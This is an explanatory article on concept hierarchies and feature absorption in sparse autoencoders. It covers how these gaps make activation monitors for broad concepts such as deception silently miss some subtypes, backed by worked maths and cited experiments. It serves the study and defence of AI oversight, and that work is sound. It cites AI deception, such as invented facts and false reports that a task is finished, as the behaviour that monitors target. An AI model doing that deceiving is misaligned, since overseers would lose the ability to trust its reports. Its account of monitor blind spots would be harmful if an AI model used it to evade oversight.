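# Concept hierarchies in sparse autoencoders and the reliability of monitors for broad categories

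## What does it mean to monitor a model for a broad concept?

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer produces one activation vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these vectors as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader. An activation monitor is a small program that reads the vectors while the model runs and reports whether a chosen concept is present.

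Developers want such monitors because the obvious alternative, reading what the model writes, may stop working well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as a reason Anthropic's interpretability team recently turned towards monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

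Some concepts are narrow, such as a mention of a particular city, while others are broad, such as deception. A monitor for deception has to respond to every form of it, including invented facts, false reports that a task is finished, and concealed mistakes.

### Concepts as directions

Most activation monitors rest on an assumption about how models store concepts. A feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum of such directions:

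$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present (zero if absent). The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption does not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, which take up two dimensions each.

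If all the feature directions were perpendicular to each other, we could read $f_i$ simply by projecting the activation onto $w_i$. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, and a language model may well represent more concepts than that. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Superposition is the use of these directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

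Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one also picks up about 0.31 of whatever its neighbour contributes. As long as few features are present at once, this interference is rare and mostly small, and a threshold can filter out much of it.

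Researchers also used superposition to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as the neuron in an image model that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That explanation is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic cases and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The dispute is mainly about neurons, but probes usually read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that there is superposition in the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream.

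### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions $w_i$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates them from a large collection of activations, without any labels. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out (with the letters slightly changed here):

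$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The vector $x$ is the model's activation, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each entry $z_j$ of the vector $z$ is the activity of one latent (a unit of the SAE). $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are the encoder's weights and biases, and $W_{dec}$ and $b_{dec}$ are the decoder's. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent fires (takes a value above zero) only when its input exceeds a threshold. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

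Training adjusts the weights to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activities multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The decoder's columns have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every column to match. Researchers really want to keep L0 low, the average number of latents that fire on one input. A count is hard to optimise directly, so many SAEs penalise the sum instead, while others fix the number of active latents or train a threshold for each latent.

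Researchers hope that each latent (a unit of the SAE) will match one feature (a property in the model), but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE of unlimited width could dedicate one latent to each activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model represents anything. The distinction between latents and features matters here because silent monitors result from mismatches between the two.

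### Two kinds of detector

Suppose a developer wants to detect deception. One option is to search a trained SAE for a latent that seems to track it and raise a flag whenever that latent fires. The other is a supervised probe. The developer collects activations from deceptive and honest text, labels them, and fits a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression. The probe computes a score

$$s(x) = v \cdot x + c$$

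and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Training chooses the direction $v$ and the constant $c$ so as to separate the two labelled groups.

Like the probe, a latent in a standard SAE takes the dot product of the activation with one direction (its row of $W_{enc}$), adds a constant, and fires above a threshold. But the probe's direction is trained to separate deceptive examples from honest ones, while the latent's is trained to minimize a combined reconstruction and sparsity loss over the whole dictionary of latents. No part of that loss rewards a latent for firing on every instance of a concept.

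Latents are attractive because they need no labels to train and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the widest of which had about 34 million latents. Among these latents, researchers found some that appeared to respond to deception, power-seeking and flattery of the user. But these were selected successes, and nobody had measured how well the latents detected those concepts.

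When researchers have chosen the concepts in advance and compared methods, supervised methods have generally done better than SAEs. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues review, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma language models, and five supervised methods beat SAE latents. (At the smaller model size, the SAE came from a different version of the model, which may have disadvantaged the latents.) Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested four conditions that might favour SAEs: few labels, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on latents won on some datasets but did worse on average than plain logistic regression in all four conditions.

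How well a probe works depends on its labels. If the labelled set contains no false reports of finished work, the probe isn't trained to catch them. A good labelled set may also be hard to build for an abstract concept, which is part of why an unsupervised latent is tempting.

### Precision, recall and the cost of a miss

Two numbers describe how a detector errs. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall is the share of true instances that it flags. If $TP$ counts the correct flags, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses, then

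$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Many papers combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds no examples of the concept.

A monitor for a broad concept can have a respectable overall score while missing one type of case entirely. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. Of those, 80 contain invented facts and 20 falsely report that a task is done. A deception monitor flags 76 of the responses with invented facts, 4 honest responses and none of the false reports. Its precision is 95%, its recall is 76% and its F1 score is 0.84.

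False alarms and misses have very different consequences for a safety monitor, because the monitor rarely makes the final decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which an activation probe that uses very little compute screens every input and passes suspicious ones to a language model that uses more. According to work cited there, such a cascade gets most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone. A false alarm leads to one extra check, while a miss usually means that the language model never checks the input. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explains that the purpose of a flag is to send an input on for further processing, and that any input the cascade does not pass on keeps the score the probe gave it.

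Precision still matters, since deception may be rare and a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. A developer can see poor precision from the false alarms, but poor recall is harder to notice because the monitor raises no alarm for the cases it misses.

An SAE's sparsity affects this trade-off between precision and recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Sparser SAEs, which have a lower L0, tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. None of the SAEs matched a supervised probe.

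### Parents and children

What makes a concept broad is that other concepts fall under it. Chanin and colleagues define the relation by implication. Feature $f_1$ is the parent and feature $f_2$ the child if

$$f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$$

so that $f_1$ is present every time $f_2$ is. Every pig is a mammal, and every occurrence of the word "short" is a word that starts with S. The relation runs one way only, since most mammals are not pigs.

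The definition concerns features in the model, which may not match the meanings of the words we use to label them. A false report of finished work is deception by the ordinary meaning of the word, but whether a model's direction for deception, if it has one, is active on every such report is an empirical question about that model. This problem hardly arises with first letters, because a word's spelling determines the label and we can test whether the model can spell it.

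The ordinary text used to train an SAE is full of such relations between parent and child concepts. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post, points out that nearly any statement of the form "X is Y" ties two concepts together, and that it is hard to think of a concept with no such tie. Some of its examples, such as "the sky is blue", are looser than implication because they are not always true, but the general point holds.

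Feature splitting is one of two different ways an SAE can handle a broad concept badly. It happens when a concept that one latent holds in a small SAE is divided among several latents in a larger one. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found no single latent for words that start with L. One latent fired on a lowercase "l" and another on a capital "L", and a classifier that used both did clearly better than one that used either alone. A monitor that used only the lowercase latent would miss the capitals. But a person could guess in advance that the concept might split by case, and using both latents largely fixes the problem.

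Splitting also need not reflect a real division inside the model, because the loss can favour finer pieces even when none exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

In feature absorption, the parent's latent fails to fire on a child's instances because the child's latent includes the parent's direction. The standard example comes from another Gemma Scope SAE, where latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short" in its various forms, fires there instead and adds some of the "starts with S" direction along with its own. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement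 because it is lower with one active latent than with two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested.

It is hard to guess that a detector for words starting with S would fail to fire on "short". *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives a similar illustration, in which a latent appears to track cities in the USA but does not fire on New York. These exceptions have no common theme that would lead a person to look for them. Researchers commonly label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. This can catch false alarms, at least among those inputs, but it cannot catch misses because it examines only cases where the latent fired.

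Inspecting a latent's top examples is also a weak test of its meaning. In an older experiment on the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues recount, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for real coordinates of the model, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing theme among the top examples is therefore not much evidence that the latent tracks that theme, and even less evidence that it tracks the whole theme.

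The same problem could arise with "deception" in place of "starts with S". Someone might label a latent "deception" because it fires strongly on invented facts and its top examples all look right. If another latent has absorbed the concept for false reports of finished work, the monitor behaves like the one in the invented case above. A reviewer who reads all 80 of its flags will find 76 of them correct and see no sign of the 20 responses it missed. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* describes the danger of trusting a "deception" latent when no true labels exist to check it against. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, another LessWrong post, gives the hypothetical example of a "deceptive behavior" latent that fires on deceptive behaviour except on Mondays, with a separate latent for deception on Mondays.

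The researchers raised this as a worry but had not observed it. The language-model experiments of Chanin and colleagues concerned spelling, where correct labels are easy to get. Testing this worry would require examples of deception sorted by kind and a count of the misses for each kind.

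## Why does a latent for a specific concept take over from a general one?

The sparsity penalty favours absorption, as with "short", because the penalty is smaller when one latent is active than when two are.

### Two directions, two dictionaries

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent $p$ stands for "animal" and the child $c$ for "dog". The activation is $p$ for animals that are not dogs (20% of inputs), $p+c$ for dogs (5%), and zero for the other 75%. The direction $c$ never occurs without $p$, because every dog is an animal.

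A dictionary is the set of directions that an SAE's latents write. At least two dictionaries, each with two latents, can rebuild these activations perfectly. The faithful dictionary $\{p,\ c\}$ has one latent per concept. The absorbing dictionary is $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the mixed direction length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
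|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (another animal) | 20% | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| $p+c$ (a dog) | 5% | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | mixed latent at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 0 (no animal) | 75% | nothing fires | nothing fires |

Two numbers matter here: L0, and the average sum of the latents' activities, called L1, which the standard penalty charges for. For the faithful dictionary they are equal:

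$$L0 = L1 = 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

For the absorbing dictionary they are

$$L0 = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, \qquad L1 = 0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$$

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the absorbing one has the lower loss because its L1 is lower. No dictionary can reconstruct these activations exactly with a lower L1. Each active latent adds a vector whose length is its activity, and these vectors must sum to the activation, so their total length is at least the length of the activation. For $p+c$ that minimum is $\sqrt{2}$, which the absorbing dictionary reaches by using only the mixed latent. The faithful dictionary adds $p$ and $c$ separately, for a total length of 2.

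The encoder now has to keep the parent latent silent on dogs. It can do this by reading the direction $p-c$:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The mixed latent's encoder vector is $\sqrt{2}\,c$, so its activation is 0 on other animals and $\sqrt{2}$ on dogs. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so a researcher who examined only that direction would take it for a perfect "animal" latent.

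As a monitor for animals, this latent has 100% precision. Animals appear in 25% of inputs and the latent fires on 20% of inputs, so its overall recall is 80%, but its recall on dogs is zero.

The reduction in L1 is $(2-\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.59, times the child's frequency, regardless of how common the parent is. Each additional child with its own latent reduces L1 further and lowers the parent latent's recall. Suppose four other kinds of animal, each with its own direction, made up 4.5% of inputs apiece, and a mixed latent absorbed the parent for each. The "animal" latent would then fire only on the remaining 2% of inputs, a recall of 8%.

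Absorption also requires a latent that specialises in the child concept, so it is most likely to affect kinds that are common and distinctive enough to have their own latent. A monitor for a broad concept could therefore catch rare kinds and miss a common one.

### The toy experiment and the proof

Chanin and colleagues tested almost exactly this example. They created four features, represented by mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each feature in its own latent.

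Next they let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, while keeping it at 5% of inputs, which matches the frequencies in the worked example. The latent for feature 0 still wrote feature 0 alone, but it stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 now wrote a mixture of the two features. In one such run, the mixed latent fired at 1.42 on inputs with both features, close to $\sqrt{2}$. The latents for the two independent features did not change.

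Only the hierarchy changed, so little else could have caused this result. Superposition wasn't the cause, because the space had far more dimensions than features, and the SAE wasn't short of latents, because it had one for every feature.

The same paper proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. The proof considers a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption ($\delta = 0$) to complete absorption ($\delta = 1$). In the notation used here, the parent latent reads $p - \delta c$ and writes $p$, while the child latent reads $c$ and writes $c + \delta p$. On an input $p+c$ the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

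$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If the parent occurs alone on a share $a$ of inputs and with the child on a share $b$, the average sum of activities is

$$a + b\,(2-\delta)$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever occurs.

The proof takes one shortcut. The direction $c + \delta p$ is longer than 1, whereas SAE training normally fixes the length of decoder columns. With the frequencies above, the formula gives 0.25 for complete absorption instead of 0.271. But the conclusion survives the correction. If we shrink the column to length 1, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, and the activities on a dog add up to

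$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This also falls continuously, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$. Near $\delta=0$, the decrease is proportional to $\delta$, while the increase that offsets it is proportional only to $\delta^2$. Even a slight move towards absorption therefore lowers the total, so gradient descent can follow the slope from the start. L0, by contrast, stays at 0.30 until the parent latent stops firing completely, then drops to 0.25.

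The proof covers only this one family of SAEs. It shows that absorption lowers the loss, but it can't show that training will find the absorbing solution. The toy experiment gives evidence that training does find it, but only in a very easy case.

### When the match is imperfect

In the basic experiment every feature had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. Real features presumably vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary while the child's stayed fixed. The parent latent then no longer fell silent on every instance of the child:

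| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption, which is the same as soft absorption. The parent latent still fires on the child's instances, but more weakly. This happens because the child latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust when the parent feature's strength changes. The numbers are consistent with a child latent that always writes about 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 in one case and 0.12 in another. When the parent feature's strength is only 0.75, the child latent already writes enough of it, and the parent latent turns off.

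Soft absorption can be as bad for a monitor as complete absorption. If a developer set the alarm threshold at half the latent's usual activity, the monitor would miss every instance of the child concept in the table.

In another variant, the hierarchy was looser, and the child occurred without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The parent latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when both were present. Absorption increases the error when the child occurs alone, because a child latent that includes the parent's direction adds that direction to the reconstruction, and the parent latent can't subtract it because activations are never negative. The amount of absorption therefore depends on how heavily the loss weighs sparsity against error. In a similar experiment with the same overlap, the parent latent fired at 0.61 on inputs containing both concepts under a weak sparsity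 penalty. When the researchers made the penalty four times stronger, it didn't fire on those inputs at all.

Absorption does not require a penalty on the sum of activities either. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch top-k SAE, which has no such penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of latents per input, averaged over a batch. They used 12 features and kept two latents per input. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child in 60% of those cases, and each of the other ten features 15% of the time. Inputs therefore had $0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14$ features on average, so using one latent for each feature would slightly exceed the limit. A mixed latent that represents the child and parent together reduces the average number of active latents to 1.90, which is within the limit. The SAE did learn this absorbing solution. When the number of active latents is fixed, absorption frees a latent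 for something else and so improves the reconstruction.

### Why an optimal dictionary has no parent–child pairs

These experiments all use a handful of artificial features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) makes no assumption about which features generated the data. He removes the encoder and considers standard dictionary learning, in which the activities can take any non-negative values that minimise the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. He then derives conditions that every optimum, local or global, must meet. At any such optimum, no latent fires only while another is active. For example, a parent latent that fires on every dog and a child latent that fires only on dogs cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary.

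Roughly, the condition is that the other latents must still vary over a wide enough range when a given latent is off. Each input on which that latent doesn't fire gives a point whose coordinates are the activities of the latents on that input, each measured relative to its own average. The angles between the given latent's direction and all the latents' directions give another point. At an optimum, this point must lie inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

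For a pair of latents A and B, the part of the condition that matters for hierarchies is simple. If $\theta$ is the angle between their directions, then

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest activity of B while A is off}}{\text{average activity of B}}$$

If A is a parent and B its child, B never fires while A is off, so the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two latents write the same direction.

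In the worked example's faithful dictionary, the directions are perpendicular, so the left-hand side is 1, the right-hand side is 0, and the condition fails. In the absorbing dictionary, the left-hand side is about 0.29. The mixed latent reaches $\sqrt{2}$, 20 times its average, while the parent latent is off, so the condition holds easily. It also holds with the roles of the two latents reversed.

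On this account, splitting replaces a general latent with latents for mutually exclusive categories, and absorption does the same, except that one of the categories is "none of the others". The "animal" latent in the absorbing dictionary, for example, is a latent for animals that have no latent of their own. Dorrell also shows that wider dictionaries divide such categories more finely. With enough latents, the solution with the lowest sparsity penalty gives each direction in the data its own latent, for the same reason that the straight line to $p+c$ was the shortest.

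To see whether real SAEs satisfy the condition, Dorrell tested one with 24,576 latents, trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI language model) with ordinary web text. He ran it on about 65,000 tokens and kept the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of them. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. A looser cut-off gave 77 million pairs, and none of those violated it either.

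This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The test uses the highest activation of one latent while the other is off, so a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. A pair might pass even if the child latent fired 324 times with its parent and only once without it. An SAE without any general latents would also pass. The result agrees with the theory, but it doesn't measure how often absorption happens.

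Dorrell did find violations when he used the same SAE on data unlike its training data, so the test can detect them. There were 22 violating pairs on activations from layer 6 and 146 on activations from layer 4. English Wikipedia produced none, but German and French Wikipedia and computer code did. In these cases, a latent with a narrow role in English started to fire almost everywhere. One such latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it fires so widely that a latent for "as" and "like" fires only where it does. In computer code, a latent that had responded to islands and beaches in English prose fires only where a latent for stray spaces also fires.

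These new hierarchies show that the dictionary no longer fits the data; they don't reflect relations between concepts. Dorrell suggests using such violations as an easy way to detect this mismatch. For someone who runs a monitor, this also means that a latent's label may not hold on unfamiliar text.

Dorrell acknowledges the theory's limits. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. He tested them only on pairs and selected larger sets of latents. They also apply to an idealised problem without an encoder, even though the encoder matters.

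### What the encoder has to do with it

In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent has encoder direction $p-c$ but decoder direction $p$. Tying the weights, so that each latent's encoder and decoder directions match, might therefore prevent absorption. When researchers tried this on the four-feature toy model, the absorption disappeared and the SAE recovered the true features despite the hierarchy. It also recovered them when the researchers packed ten features into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

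In the worked example, tying helps because it gives the absorbing dictionary a reconstruction error that the faithful one does not have. On a dog, a tied parent latent has activation $p\cdot(p+c) = 1$ and a tied mixed latent has activation $\sqrt{2}$, so together they would reconstruct $2p + c$, which contains the animal direction twice.

But tying works only because each latent reads the activation independently of the others. In the encoder that Dorrell derives for an optimal code, the weights are also tied, but each active latent suppresses others whose directions overlap with its own. In the worked example, the mixed latent would subtract $\sqrt{2}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$ from the parent latent's reading on a dog, which leaves zero, so the parent latent would again be inactive. Tied weights remove absorption from the toy model by making the optimal code unreachable, even though that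 code would still score better on the objective.

Real SAEs generally don't tie their weights, and their encoder and decoder directions differ. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the average cosine similarity between a latent's two directions is about 0.8 for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, and drops to about 0.55 in early layers. The average for SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B is well below the Gemma values. In the worked example, complete absorption of a single child would give about 0.71 for both latents. This comparison is only suggestive because, as Chanin and colleagues point out, the mismatch can have other causes. With superposition, for example, the encoder direction may differ from the decoder direction because this reduces interference from unrelated features.

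### Does training reach the optimum?

The optimum of a loss and the result of training can be different things, and two papers suggest that this matters for absorption.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) identify a second cause of absorption in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study partial minima, which are solutions that training cannot improve by changing only the encoder or only the decoder while each latent keeps responding to the same features. They prove that hierarchical concepts give rise to partial minima in which one latent responds to some of the specific concepts and another responds to the rest. Training could therefore get stuck in an absorbing solution even when a better one exists. They also show that an SAE can have almost no reconstruction error and still recover none of the true features.

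Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, created 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions, grouped them in pairs, and varied the fraction of pairs in which one feature was the parent of the other. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent merged two of them in the way the theory predicts for a single pair, even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result.

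These SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched no single feature. On an average input, between 23% and 48% of the latents fired, although at most about 3% of the true features were present. Absorption as described here requires a recognisable latent for the parent, and these SAEs had hardly any recognisable latents.

The experiment is therefore a reason not to treat results about optima as predictions about every trained SAE. It is less informative about the SAEs that people use, because those fire a much smaller share of their latents and some of the latents track recognisable concepts. Plascencia lists further differences from earlier toy models, including more simultaneously active features and a plain L1 design without the auxiliary techniques that many SAEs use. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs trained on language models,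 and that evidence does not depend on what the optimum of the loss is.

### The reverse case: a parent that replaces its children

A general latent can also take over from specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this "parent absorption", and their use of the word invites confusion. They consider a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that share a parent direction for fruit. Each child is the sum of the parent direction and a perpendicular direction of its own, with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are present at once, an SAE can represent them exactly with $k$ child latents. Alternatively, it can use the parent latent alone and leave out everything that distinguishes the children. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, the two options cost

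$$\text{children: } \lambda k \qquad\qquad \text{parent alone: } \lambda + \alpha^2 k$$

The parent alone is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. There is no threshold when only one child is present, because both options use one latent and the parent alone leaves an error. The effect depends on several children appearing together, whereas in the dog example a single child is enough.

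The effect on monitors is also the opposite. If the fruit latent replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear, a monitor for fruit still works, but a monitor for apples fails. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured.

In artificial data, the point at which parent coding became more efficient was within 15% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings tested. The evidence from a real model, the small Pythia-160m, is more tentative. The preregistered measure gave a correlation in the wrong direction, which the researchers traced to the size of the concept families. They then developed a different measure, which showed the predicted relation on held-out word families.

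### Is the hole in the model or in the tool?

A general latent can fail to fire on a specific concept even when the activations represent that concept as an instance of the general one. This happens in the toy experiments, where the researchers put the parent's direction into every activation that contained the child, so the failure must come from the SAE. In the worked example, a probe that read the direction $p$ would score 1 on dogs and on other animals alike. The SAE's reconstruction also contains $p$ at full strength on every dog, but the one latent that the monitor reads does not fire.

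If an optimal dictionary excludes parent–child pairs of latents whatever the model represents, as Dorrell's result implies, then the absence of these pairs from an SAE is not, in general, evidence that the model lacks such hierarchies.

A hole could also come from the model rather than the SAE. Suppose a model represented dogs by their own direction $d$, with no animal component. An SAE with the dictionary $\{p, d\}$ would have one latent that fired on all other animals and one that fired on dogs, which is exactly the firing pattern of the absorbing dictionary.

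We can distinguish the two cases by comparing the decoder directions with $p$. The mixed latent in the absorbing dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, while a separate dog direction perpendicular to $p$ would have a similarity of zero. A supervised probe is another check. For "short", a first-letter probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it, so the failure was in the SAE rather than in the model.

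The two cases need different fixes. If the SAE has absorbed the general concept into the specific latent, a developer can recover the missed instances by reading the same activations in another way. If the model itself keeps the specific concept apart from the general one, a cleaner general latent would still miss it, so the monitor also needs a detector for the specific concept.

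## How is absorption measured, and how much of it is there?

We need a correct label for every input to count how often a latent fails to activate when it should. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with first-letter spelling because a program can read the first letter directly from each token. Most later measurements use the same task.

### The first-letter task

Spelling also suits the question because the hierarchy is exact, SAEs often have single-word latents that can absorb a more general direction, and many examples are available. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.

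A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it must learn which letter the token starts with. The prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with "D". The researchers read the activation at the token "dog". They train a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and test it on the rest. In experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the probes identified the correct letter for 95.8% of the test tokens, so the activations contain this information.

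### What happens on "short"

Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 1085 fires in its place.

Chanin and colleagues first checked whether latent 1085 adds the "starts with S" direction. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

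The model might still ignore this component and get the letter from somewhere else. To test this, the researchers used ablation, which means setting one latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. Their measure was

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's logit for letter $l$ (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and $y$ is the correct letter. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that nothing changed except the ablated latent. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6. The effects of all the other latents were well below 0.5.

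Latent 1085 also writes other information about the word "short", which could have caused the drop. The researchers therefore removed the probe direction from the latent's output and repeated the ablation. This time it had no significant effect, so the model was using the S component of latent 1085 to spell the word.

### The original metric

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a procedure that they could run on hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, it works as follows:

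1. Find the main latents. Train a probe on the SAE's latents with a penalty that favours few of them, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. Start with $k=1$ and add a latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L".
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe on the model's activations classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
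3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The researchers used integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids a separate run of the model for each latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the estimated number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

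The researchers chose the thresholds by manual inspection, but say the results do not depend much on them. For example, any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about equally well in step 4.

The absorption rate counts only the misses where a single other latent clearly takes over, so it can be lower than the share of tokens that the main latents miss. If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 200 of them, and a single other latent clearly takes over on 60, then the absorption rate is 6% and the main latents' recall is 80%.

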